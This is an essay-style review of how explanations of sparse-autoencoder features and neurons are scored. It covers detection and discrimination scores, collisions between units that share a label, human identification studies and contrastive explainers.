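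*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explains part of the instability. In the middle layers of the models it studies, 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild this direction from many combinations of features, and each run finds a different one. Removing one of these features greatly worsens the model's predictions, so they look important. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run. Training the SAEs without this direction raised that figure to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But the rate for the whole dictionary hardly changed, staying between 44% and 68%, so most of the instability must have other causes.

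Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely recurred across runs, but the directions of these features together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps of a town can cover the same streets but draw the district boundaries in different places.

The explanations of unstable features were also more likely to contain the word "substring" (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features). GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from the explanation alone with 88% accuracy. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely to have perfect detection scores.

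If the boundary between an unstable feature and its neighbour changes with every training run, an explanation of how they differ can be correct for one SAE and describe nothing in the next. It therefore has to specify which SAE it describes, even when the SAEs share the same layer, dictionary size and training data.

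## Scores that test whether an explanation singles out its unit

McCann gives a short proof that detection scoring cannot reveal a collision. If units $f$ and $g$ have the same explanation and fire on exactly the same texts of a test set, they get the same detection score, because the score depends only on the explanation and the test texts on which the unit fires.

This shows very little, because if two units fire on the same texts, no explanation of when they fire could separate them on those texts. Collisions matter only when the units fire similarly but not identically, since a better explanation could then tell them apart. McCann expects such units to have highly correlated detection scores, and the maximum difference between their scores is easy to calculate.

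Suppose two units, $f$ and $g$, have the same explanation, and let $\delta$ be the share of test texts on which only one of them fires. The judge gives the same answer for both units on every text. That answer is right for exactly one unit on the texts where they differ, and right for both or neither on the rest. The two accuracies therefore differ by at most $\delta$, and their average can be as high as $1-\delta/2$. If $f$ and $g$ differ on 4 of 100 texts, both can score 0.98 with an explanation that doesn't distinguish them.

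In practice each unit also has its own test texts, so even units that never fire together can share a label and score well, as the two "stop" features did. Texts that fire a neighbouring unit can reveal the problem, but randomly chosen texts on which the unit is silent rarely do.

### The discrimination score

McCann's proposed remedy is to test each explanation on texts like that. Let $D(f)$ be a set of $k$ neighbours of the target $f$. For each neighbour $g$, the test draws pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, fires the target but not the neighbour, and the other, $t^-$, fires the neighbour but not the target. The judge $J$ reads the target's explanation $E(f)$ and says how likely the target is to fire on each text. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher number, averaged over the neighbours:

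$$S_{disc}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\big]$$

Suppose the target fires on plural animate nouns that are the subject of a sentence, as in "The dogs barked". An inanimate neighbour fires on "The tables wobbled", and an object neighbour fires on "She fed the dogs". With four pairs for each neighbour, three explanations might do as follows:

| Explanation | Inanimate neighbour | Object neighbour | Score |
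|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "plural animate nouns as subjects" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Where the explanation fits both texts, the judge has nothing to go on and wins half the pairs by luck.

The printed formula doesn't quite give these numbers because it counts a tie as a failure. Many judges answer only yes or no. Given "plural animate nouns", such a judge answers yes to both "The dogs barked" and "She fed the dogs", so the explanation wins none of its 4 comparisons with the object neighbour and its score drops to 0.5. "Plural nouns" would get 0, although McCann says an explanation true of both units should get about 0.5. Giving half a point for a tie, as the AUROC does, fixes this. Another solution, which Paulo and colleagues suggest, is to read the judge's confidence from the probabilities it assigns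 to its answers.

A more serious defect is that some neighbours leave no pairs to test. The feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello" never fires without the feature for all greeted names, so no text fires the first and not the second. Letting $t^+$ fire both would fix this case, since "Hello Tom" could then be compared with "Hello Anna". It would not help when the greeted-names feature is the target, because every text that fires its "Tom" neighbour also fires the target, which leaves no $t^-$. Dropping such neighbours would remove some of the closest ones. Even an exact duplicate of the target would be dropped, and the target's explanation could still score 1.

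The score also depends on which neighbours are used. Against the inanimate neighbour alone, "plural animate nouns" scores 1, and against the object neighbour alone it scores 0.5. McCann's rule ranks neighbours by how much their firing overlaps with the target's, so it would favour neither, since neither ever fires on the same token as the target. McCann conjectures that different rules would rank explanations in a similar order but hasn't checked. Scores from dictionaries of different sizes are also hard to compare, because a larger dictionary probably has closer neighbours.

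McCann suggests using eight neighbours and four pairs each, or 32 pairs per feature, and estimates that this would cost roughly 32 times as much as a detection score. That looks too high, because 32 pairs contain only 64 texts. Paulo and colleagues' price of $588 per 100,000 features covers judging 100 texts per feature, five at a time. At that rate, judging 64 texts per feature would cost about $380. Even judging one text per call would take 64 calls per feature instead of 20, at about three times the cost of detection. Finding the texts may be harder than judging them, since many features rarely fire. The sample is also small enough that an unhelpful explanation would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09, so a score of 0.6 for one feature could easily be chance.

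McCann proposed the score without testing it, and nobody seems to have published a test since. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment from 2024, in which EleutherAI tried a version of detection where the texts presumed not to activate the target were those that most strongly activated the ten units closest to it in direction. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and it recovered as the texts came from more distant units.

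However, EleutherAI did not remove texts that also fired the target, so the judge's correct answers could be marked wrong. If a share $r$ of the neighbours' texts also fire the target, a perfect explanation scores $1-r/2$, or 0.75 when half of them do. This flaw alone would therefore explain a fall to chance only if nearly all of the texts fired the target. In the later comparison across eight models, which used texts that did not fire the target, the drop was smaller, from an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.68. I trust that figure more.

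### Dividing by the number of shared labels

McCann also proposes a cheaper correction, which needs no new judging. It divides the detection score by the number of features that carry the same label:

$$S_{adj}(f)=\frac{S_{det}(f)}{|C_E(f)|}$$

If the label "plural nouns" has a detection score of 0.95 and 101 features share it, the adjusted score is about 0.009. If every label in McCann's collection had a detection score of 0.95, the average adjusted score would be 0.31.

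The penalty is harsh even when only two features share a label. An accurate label's score then drops from 0.95 to 0.475, below the 0.5 that a useless but unique label gets by chance. The penalty is also very easy to avoid by rewording the label. If an explainer changes one feature's label to "nouns in the plural", that feature's cluster shrinks to one and its score returns to 0.95, although the reader learns nothing new. Machine-written explanations are usually long enough to differ in wording, so the correction would hardly affect them. Counting all the features that a label fits, whatever their own labels say, would prevent this, but it would require checking the label against many features.

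### Picking one unit out of several

A more direct test is to give a reader one explanation and $k$ candidate units, each represented by some texts that activate it, and ask which unit the explanation describes. Rewording doesn't help, because the reader never compares labels. A reader who guesses at random is right $1/k$ of the time.

Even a perfect explanation may score below 100%, because the target may have an exact duplicate among the candidates. The reader then has to guess between the two and will be right half the time on average. If one target in five has such a duplicate, the highest expected score for the whole test is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

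Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a test that could help estimate the ceiling. The judge sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, plus one further text, and says which feature the further text is more likely to activate. The judge sees no explanation of either feature. If the judge can't choose correctly from these texts, a short explanation will probably not help much. The researchers designed the test partly because SAEs contain clusters of closely related features. But their comparison of SAE types reports results for random pairs of features, which are much easier to tell apart.

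Results are easier to compare across different values of $k$ in bits. If the reader states a probability $q$ for the correct unit, the information gained is the average of

$$\log_2(kq)$$

With eight candidates, a reader who is certain and right gains 3 bits, and one who gives every candidate a probability of 1/8 gains nothing. A reader who narrows the choice to two and considers them equally likely gives the correct unit a probability of 1/2 and gains 2 bits.

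Recording only the final answer loses some of this. If the share of correct answers is $p$ and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other candidates, the information is

$$\log_2 k + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

The formula gives only 0.6 bits for eight candidates and 50% correct answers. It gives the same score to a reader who always narrows the choice to two units and guesses as to one who knows the answer half the time and otherwise picks a wrong unit at random. A test with eight candidates can show at most 3 bits, while picking one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14.

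*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar test. Goodfire found the ten nearest neighbours of each label in an embedding space. It then gave a language model the label and four texts, one that activated the feature and three distractors, and had the model pick one. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature and concluded that its labels can distinguish even similar features. Paulo and colleagues cite the same work, along with EleutherAI's, as evidence that a significant fraction of explanations can't do so. Both claims can be true, because labels that often distinguish similar features can still fail in a significant fraction of cases.

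One can also run the task in reverse, from a description to a unit. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents get the name of a concept and search for the feature that matches it best. Looking for a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol first retrieved the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. None of these lists contained the feature it finally chose, which it found by widening the search to the top 500 and writing new texts to compare the candidates. For instance, a Spanish text strongly activated a candidate that responded to Sundays but did not activate Sol's choice. For real estate, seven of nine runs across three models settled on the same feature. This agreement is encouraging, but the agents ran experiments on the features, which someone who only reads a description cannot do.

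### FADE and other measures of specificity

Several other scores from 2025 and 2026 measure something called specificity or purity. They mostly contrast texts, and none of those below compares named units. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the explanation, and the score is high if the unit fires more strongly on them than on random texts.
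- Responsiveness: a language model rates whether natural texts express the concept, and the score is high if the unit fires more strongly on those that do.
- Purity: the score is high if the texts that fire the unit most strongly all express the concept.
- Faithfulness: the score is high if changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

Purity measures whether the unit is specific to the concept, not whether the explanation is specific to the unit. One feature in the paper fires on the expression "under someone's belt", and its explanation is just "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because the texts that activate the feature mention belts, but clarity is low because a language model told to write about belts rarely uses that expression.

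Clarity can therefore detect some collisions without looking at any other unit. Suppose $n$ features split a concept evenly and share one label, and the language model writes texts that cover the whole concept. Each feature then fires on $1/n$ of the texts. Its clarity, $|2\times\mathrm{AUROC}-1|$, is also $1/n$ if ties count as half. For eleven features labelled "San Francisco", it would be about 0.09. This is the same penalty as in the collision-adjusted score, except that rewording the label doesn't avoid it. But features that all fire on the same texts can share a label and each have a clarity of 1.

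Puri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they increased the dictionary from about 16,000 features to about 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 with their own explainer and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's labels. Purity fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.66 and from 0.60 to 0.56 respectively. They suspect that the larger dictionary divides concepts more finely and that explainers struggle to put the finer concepts into words.

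Clarity can also be low because the feature fails to fire on texts that it should fire on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates the two causes by testing the feature without an explanation. A language model reads texts that fire the feature and writes similar ones, and the score is how often the feature fires on the new texts. If it fires on only 60% of them, an explanation is unlikely to do better.

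*SAEVerbalizer* includes a more informal measure, in which a judge reads an explanation and texts on which one feature fires, then rates from 1 to 5 how clearly and specifically the explanation describes them. A score of 4 allows "minor overbreadth". Since the judge sees no other features, "plural animate nouns" could get a 5 for every feature given that explanation.

Any of these scores should at least change when the explanations are wrong, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common scores stay the same after massive changes to the concept labels, the record of which inputs contain a concept. The discrimination score could be checked in a similar way by swapping the explanations of two neighbours. The score should fall from near 1 to near 0 if the explanations tell the two units apart, and stay at 0.5 if the units share an explanation.

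### How to get a high score with a bad explanation

McCann uses Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it) to argue that explainers optimised for detection will drift towards generic labels. Explainers optimised for discrimination would have their own problems.

The discrimination score never uses a text on which both the target and the neighbour are inactive. Suppose a unit responds to pets and its neighbours respond to vehicles and plants. The explanation "anything except vehicles and plants" identifies the target's text in every pair and scores 1, though it doesn't mention pets. It does poorly on detection because most random texts mention neither vehicles nor plants, so the judge accepts nearly all of them and balanced accuracy is close to 0.5.

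Listing rare words is harder to catch. Suppose the explainer has seen the test texts and changes "plural animate nouns" to "plural animate nouns, such as 'geese', 'nuns', 'voters' and 'dentists'". If each of the four texts that fire the target contains one of these words, and the object neighbour's texts contain none, the explanation wins all four pairs instead of two. The discrimination score rises from 0.75 to 1. Detection stays high because the explanation still includes the general description. The listed words would rarely appear in new texts, so the score would fall back to about 0.75. The same trick works in the test with $k$ units, where the reader can look for the quoted word. Both tests therefore need texts that the explainer never saw.

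Puri and colleagues' baselines show how well a list of words can do on the scores that contrast texts. One used TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words frequent in some texts and rare elsewhere. Another, called unembedding, listed the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce.

| Measure | Puri and colleagues' explainer | Neuronpedia's labels | TF-IDF word list | Unembedding word list |
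|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

TF-IDF does about as well as Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model wrote. Contrasting units instead of texts might not change this, since words that are rare elsewhere are often what separates a unit from its neighbours.

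### Tests of causal effect

An explanation can pass both detection and discrimination and still be wrong about what the unit does in the model. In the table above, the unembedding baseline has the lowest clarity but the highest faithfulness, so neither kind of score can replace the other. Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and their score for interventions.

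*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against both the neurons' firing and their effects. For 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fit its explanation, and the explanation fit 50% of the texts on which the neuron fired. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score.

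The researchers tested neurons' effects by moving activations from one text to another. For example, they recorded a neuron's value while the model read "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model read "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. No single neuron that they tried changed the answer, so they intervened on groups. Groups picked by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups on every task except those with numbers. Groups picked by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so there were groups of neurons that could change the answer.

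The researchers also point out that neurons with the same vague explanation may do different jobs. A first-layer neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number, while a middle-layer neuron with the same label compares two numbers. If both fire on the same texts, no score based on firing can distinguish them, but an intervention might.

Ordinary intervention scores don't settle which unit an explanation describes, however. Paulo and colleagues' version measures how much more probable the explanation $z$ becomes to a language model after it reads text written under the intervention, compared with normal text:

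$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with intervention})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If two features make the model write about reputation, the explanation "words related to reputation" gets a good score for both. McCann accepts that intervention scores share this weakness, though they come closer to identifying a unit than detection scores do. Replacing the normal text with text written under an intervention on a neighbour would turn the intervention score into a causal version of the discrimination score.

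Features of image models can also fire on similar inputs but have different effects. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed the activation of one SAE feature at a time and turned the result back into a picture. Of two features that fired on nearly the same images and regions, one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

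They then tested which kind of evidence best helps a judge predict firing. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-5.6-Terra was shown five pairs of similar images and had to pick the image in each pair that fired the feature more. With only a written explanation, it was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the images and the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 61% to 75%, when it saw the images that fired the feature most strongly instead of the text, and adding images with low activations raised it to 68% to 77%. Adding the altered pictures as well raised accuracy by another one or two points in most cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in one. The gain may be small because the test measures only how well the judge predicts firing, while the altered pictures mainly show what a feature does.

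## Whether people can identify a unit from its explanation

A language model judges nearly all of these tests, but the explanations are for people. A high score helps a researcher only if someone who reads the explanation can find the right unit. Researchers who study referring expressions checked their automatic scores against people's choices years ago, since it is easy to show people seven pictures and ask them to click on the one described.

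### Scores and clicks

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared two ways of grading 15 systems from a competition. The systems chose attributes to describe furniture and photographs of people from the TUNA collection, and a fixed template turned the attributes into words. One way of grading measured how similar the results were to descriptions that people wrote, using the Dice score and seven other measures.

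The other kind came from two experiments in which participants read a description and clicked on the one of seven pictures they thought it meant. Each experiment had 30 participants and 2,250 trials, or 150 per system. In the first, the description and the pictures appeared together. In the second, participants called up the pictures after reading, so the researchers could time reading and searching separately.

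None of the eight measures predicted faster or more accurate identification. The only significant correlation went the wrong way, with better scores on one measure of shared wording going with slower reading. These are five of the systems in the second experiment:

| System | Dice | Reading time | Search time | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.770 | 1.84 s | 2.19 s | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0.750 | 1.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.0% |
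| TITCH-RS+ | 0.669 | 1.28 s | 1.81 s | 1.3% |
| NIL | 0.625 | 1.48 s | 1.96 s | 5.3% |
| IS-FBS | 0.368 | 1.46 s | 2.18 s | 7.3% |

IS-FBN came closest to the human descriptions, but its readers were the slowest. IS-FBS, which always gave the shortest distinguishing description, had the most wrong clicks. Gatt and Belz analysed the same experiment more fully in *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation* and found that systems with more minimal descriptions had longer search times (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that minimal descriptions were harder to use because they often left out the type of object, such as "chair", when the type didn't rule out any other objects.

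The lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence that Dice scores don't predict errors. With 15 systems, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.51 to be significant. The correlation between Dice and wrong clicks was −0.39, so more humanlike descriptions tended to produce fewer errors, though the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.15. Any score would have had trouble predicting the error rates, because they were noisy. Errors were rare, with between 2 and 11 per system in the second experiment. The systems' error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment, and the rates from the two experiments did not correlate significantly with each other.

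A more important limit for model units is that every system's descriptions were distinguishing, so the second experiment can't show how readers cope with a description that fits several candidates, as "plural nouns" does. Participants in that experiment clicked on the right picture about 96% of the time, when guessing would give 14%. This supports the classic definition, because a description that meets it nearly always works when the reader can see the properties.

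The automatic measures also differed from detection scoring because they compared one text with another, whereas a detection judge uses the explanation to decide which inputs activate the unit. The warning applies most directly to comparisons with human wording, such as the one Hernandez and colleagues used for MILAN.

### What ratings miss

Asking people to rate a description is easier than having them use it. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, had reason to distrust such ratings, because readers in their earlier study gave nearly the same ratings to referring expressions from people, neural networks and a simple set of rules.

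For the new study, 128 people read short texts about subjects such as a college in India. They rated each text for clarity, grammar and coherence, as before. They also said whether an expression like "the school" referred to the college, and suggested a better wording if they could think of one.

This time the human texts got significantly higher ratings than those of all four systems. For clarity, they averaged 5.17 out of 7, compared with 4.40 to 4.79 for the systems. The extra tasks may have made people read more carefully, though the study had no group that only gave ratings. The four systems' overall ratings still barely differed.

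The questions about reference separated the systems better. On topics absent from the training data, the two neural networks' expressions succeeded 66% and 71% of the time, while the rules' expressions succeeded more than 99% of the time. The ratings for those topics also fell, so they reflected the worst failures. But across all the texts, the number of expressions that readers confirmed as successful explained only about 1% of the variation in clarity ratings. The rules succeeded most often because they mostly repeated names, yet readers rewrote 28% of their expressions, compared with 20% of the human ones.

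However, the question named the college and asked whether "the school" meant it, so participants didn't have to identify the college themselves. Chen and colleagues also counted the 856 full names among the 1,325 expressions as successes without asking participants about them.

Ratings of unit explanations have a similar weakness, since a person who sees only one feature's texts at a time could give "plural nouns" the top rating for every feature with that label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most human studies of vision neurons have worked this way. Raters see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and say how well the description matches them. This can show that a description is too narrow, but not that it also fits images that don't activate the neuron. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations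 for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 participants likewise rated explanations of 60 neurons from 1 to 5.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead ask people whether a concept is present in an image and compare the answers with the neuron's activations. Even for clear concepts such as lizards, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept is rare and appears in only 1% of images, a rater with this error rate correctly says yes to 0.87% of all images and wrongly says yes to 12.9%, so only one yes in 16 is right. If three raters err independently and all say yes, they are right about 75% of the time.

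In the largest human study of units, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants looked at example images rather than explanations of a unit and judged which new image would activate it. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units. It measures how well people can learn a unit's behaviour from examples, which is closer to intruder detection than to reading a label.

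### Choosing between two texts

In June 2026, He and colleagues had three annotators each judge 50 SAE features. For each feature, the annotators read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly fired the feature and one that was similar in meaning but didn't fire it at all. They then chose the text they thought would fire the feature. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers out of 50.

| Source of the explanation | Average correct, out of 50 | Share correct | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
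|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 62% | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 27% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 75% |

Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. SAEExplainer is the explainer that He and colleagues trained themselves. The last column assumes that an annotator either knew the answer or guessed, and that half of the guesses were correct.

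Three annotators who guessed every time would average between 21 and 29 correct answers out of 50 in 95% of cases, so even the default labels helped a little. The gap between the default labels and SAEExplainer is probably too large to be chance. The gap between Claude and SAEExplainer is three features out of 50, which could easily be chance. If annotators saw the same two texts with several explanations, they could also have learned the answer from a good explanation and reused it for a worse one.

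People may not be able to score much higher than 87%. A reader who misjudges 13% of texts, as Oikarinen and colleagues' raters did with images, and flips a coin when both texts seem to fit would choose correctly only 87% of the time, even with a perfect explanation. This is a rough estimate, because careful annotators might do better than crowd workers, and texts may be easier or harder to judge than images.

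The test is harder than ordinary detection because the silent text, which doesn't activate the feature, is similar to the text that does. But He and colleagues didn't choose the silent text to activate any particular neighbouring feature. An annotator could therefore get every answer right with an explanation that also fits three other features, as long as none of the silent texts activated those features.

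The same paper also reports a test without human readers that comes closer to a choice between units. The model writes three sets of texts, each with a different feature turned up. A judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the explanation of one of these features and picks the set that matches it. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Across six layers in three models, the judge was right 38% to 77% of the time with SAEExplainer's explanations and 33% to 69% with Neuronpedia's default labels. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, the judge was right at most 40% of the time with any explainer's explanations. The other two features were random, so a broad explanation would often be enough to pick the right set. The test would measure whether an explanation singles out its feature by the feature's effects if the other two were close neighbours of that feature.

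### Predicting where a unit fires

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran a small user study on two features from an SAE for a vision model, one for tree branches and one for water. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. For each feature, participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with a number from 0 to 2 in each square showing how strongly the feature fired there. They wrote down what they thought the feature responded to and then predicted the numbers for ten new photographs.

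On average, the participants' predictions correlated with the real values at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma, a language model that worked from captions of the squares, reached 0.66 and 0.88, so its scores overestimated how well people would do on these two features. But in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, Claude mostly did worse than people, so there may be no general rule for converting a model's score into a person's.

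Chiaburu and colleagues stress a different number, the correlation between Gemma's scores and people's scores over 14 photographs. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, which includes both very weak and very strong relationships. The photographs also come from only two features.

Participants predicted from their own explanations and the examples, so the study doesn't show whether they could have used someone else's explanations. They also didn't have to tell the two features apart. That would have been easy for anyone who wrote "branches" and "water", but some answers were less distinctive. One participant thought the first feature might relate to the animal's habitat or size, and an answer about the second feature begins "Again the model seems to pay attention at the animal's surroundings".

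### Reading two features together

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers, each with one to three years of experience, use the DECODE system to look for faults in a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. In the first stage, the researchers saw pairs of features with similar directions. Each feature came with its best-scoring explanation and eight texts that activated it. The researchers had to decide whether the two features divided a concept at a sensible boundary.

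One of the researchers found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", next to another that fired only on "state". The first seemed to fire on every word with that beginning except "state". Each explanation was accurate when read alone, and the researcher saw the fault only by comparing the two features.

The SAE is at fault, but the first feature's explanation now needs an exception, as in "words that start with L, except 'lion'". Without the exception, a reader would wrongly expect the feature to fire on "lion".

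The researchers judged 59, 79 and 59 pairs, taking 28 to 50 seconds a pair. The dictionary has about 134 million possible pairs, so DECODE showed them only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Classifiers trained on their answers then sorted the rest. The final counts of arbitrarily split features were 57, 18 and 42, which suggests that such splits are rare, but also that the researchers and their classifiers had different standards for calling a split arbitrary. These are not counts of collisions, because two features with a sensible boundary between them can still have the same label.

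The researchers in the study hardly used the automatic scores. When Kim and colleagues instead classified features using fixed cut-offs on scores and similarity, 58% of the features with no coherent pattern were classified as well explained. The cut-offs correctly identified 10% of such features, while the researchers' sessions identified 67% to 87%. However, a feature needed an average score of only 0.35 to pass, when guessing gives 0.5. The comparison therefore shows that a lenient cut-off lets bad features through, but provides little evidence about features with high scores. The correct answers were also one author's judgement, made with help from Claude.

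Another case shows how an adequate explanation can fail its reader. One researcher read the summary "missing" for a feature and found few matches in the texts that made it fire. The researcher marked the explanation as needing revision, but changed the verdict after noticing phrases like "citation omitted". This resembles the trouble with "the magenta plug", where the description is true but the hearer doesn't recognise what it applies to. A language model that has seen many legal texts might not have this problem, in which case its score wouldn't reveal the difficulty for human readers.

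### A test with units as the choices

No published study seems to have given people an explanation and asked them to pick out its unit from several, though people have chosen between units on other evidence. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), ten volunteers judged matches for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B that respond to sums of two digits. For each target feature, they marked which candidates had the same meaning and which was the best match. They could inspect the target's behaviour, so they were comparing units with each other rather than with a description.

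Researchers could give people the test with several candidate units by adapting Belz and Gatt's second experiment. A participant reads an explanation and then opens seven panels, each showing eight texts on which one unit fires, with the tokens where it fires marked. One panel shows the target and the other six show its neighbours, which researchers choose by firing and direction before anyone writes an explanation. The participant clicks on a panel and says how confident they are. As in the automatic version, the texts must be new to the explainer.

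Three conditions would be enough to interpret the results. One group of participants would get an ordinary explanation, and another would get one from an explainer that had seen the neighbouring units. A third group would get no explanation, only eight more texts that activate the target unit, to help estimate the best achievable performance.

Fourteen groups of seven similar units would give 98 targets if every unit is used as a target. If 84 participants each see every group once, each target could have four readers per condition, or 392 trials per condition. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% correct, or somewhat less if some units are much harder to identify than others. At two minutes a trial, each participant would need about half an hour.

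The wrong answers would show which units people confuse. If readers of unit a's explanation often pick b, and readers of b's often pick a, the two explanations don't let people tell the units apart in practice, even if they are worded differently. The experiment could also show whether units with high detection scores are easier to find, but that comparison would need more than four readers per unit, because four give only a rough success rate.

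A correct click wouldn't prove that the explanation is accurate. Suppose the explanation is "words beginning with 'sta'", and one panel contains "station" and "static" while another contains only "state". The explanation fits both, but a reader will probably pick the first panel, reasoning that an explainer who meant the second would have written "the word 'state'". The reader would then have found the right unit but may still wrongly expect it to fire on "state". To detect such errors, the experimenter should follow each click by showing the reader a text from a neighbour's panel and asking whether the chosen unit would fire on it.

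## Explainers built to tell similar units apart

Most explainers receive texts from only one unit, and those texts don't show which properties distinguish it from similar units. Suppose an explainer receives "The dogs barked" and "Two nurses waved", with the nouns marked. Both nouns are plural, animate and English, and both are subjects. The label needs the word "animate" if the unit's closest neighbour fires on "tables", but "English" if that neighbour fires on the French "chiens". The explainer receives the same texts in both cases, so it can't determine which word to include. MILAN's penalty on common wording doesn't help, since neither word is especially common.

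Listing every shared property isn't a good solution, because some properties are shared only because of which examples were sampled. A neuron that responds to spider webs will have spiders in most of its top images, and an explainer given only those images will probably label it a spider neuron. Examples that don't activate the unit can expose this kind of mistake. But choosing between "animate" and "English" requires information about other units, which most of the methods below don't supply.

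### Images that leave the neuron quiet

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON. The method crops the images that activate a feature most strongly and finds captions that match the crops, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. It then ranks the concepts these captions share and removes any that it also extracts from images that activate the feature only weakly.

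Deleting words that also describe the quiet images can remove part of a correct explanation. If a neuron fires on brown dogs and the quiet images show white dogs, deleting "dog" leaves only "brown". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) points out that only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, and that FALCON then moved on to groups of neurons. The paper's own method keeps the quiet images but doesn't delete words.

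The method pairs each of a neuron's top images with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. A vision-language model then sees nine images of each kind and names three concepts present in all the top images and absent from the less activating ones. Ma and colleagues do the same for text, using similar sentences that do not activate the unit.

For 200 features of an SAE trained on CLIP, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images. Some of the extra variety could be rewording, but the new labels also tracked the features' activations significantly better for all except one of the vision-language models tried.

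The second part of the method chooses the best label from a list of candidates. CLIP gives every image and every label an embedding of length 1. If $p$ is the embedding of a top image and $q$ that of its quiet partner, the method removes some of what they share:

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p\cdot q)\,q$$

It then averages $v$ over all the pairs, giving more weight to the images that activate the neuron most, and picks the label that best matches this average.

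Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, but its top images show cats sitting in cartons. In a simplified embedding where the first number stands for "carton" and the second for "cat", a top image might be (0.6, 0.8) and a quiet image of a cat (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6. The subtraction gives (0.6, 0) with $\gamma$ at 1 and (0.6, 0.4) with $\gamma$ at 0.5, so "carton" scores higher in both cases.

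To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each one, as Kopf and colleagues did, and measured the neuron's average activation on them as a percentage of its maximum on real images. SemanticLens is an earlier method without the subtraction:

| Network | SemanticLens, fixed list of labels | New method, fixed list | New method, adding labels written from top images | New method, adding labels written from top and quiet images |
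|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35% | 37% | 41% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 34% | 39% | 41% |
| SAE, top-k version | 50% | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| SAE, standard version | 29% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Quiet images therefore helped more when the method chose among labels than when the vision-language model wrote the labels. In the second case, the images added about two points at most. SemanticLens also doesn't weight by activation, so the subtraction may not explain all of the first gain. But scores generally rose with $\gamma$ on the two networks where the researchers varied it.

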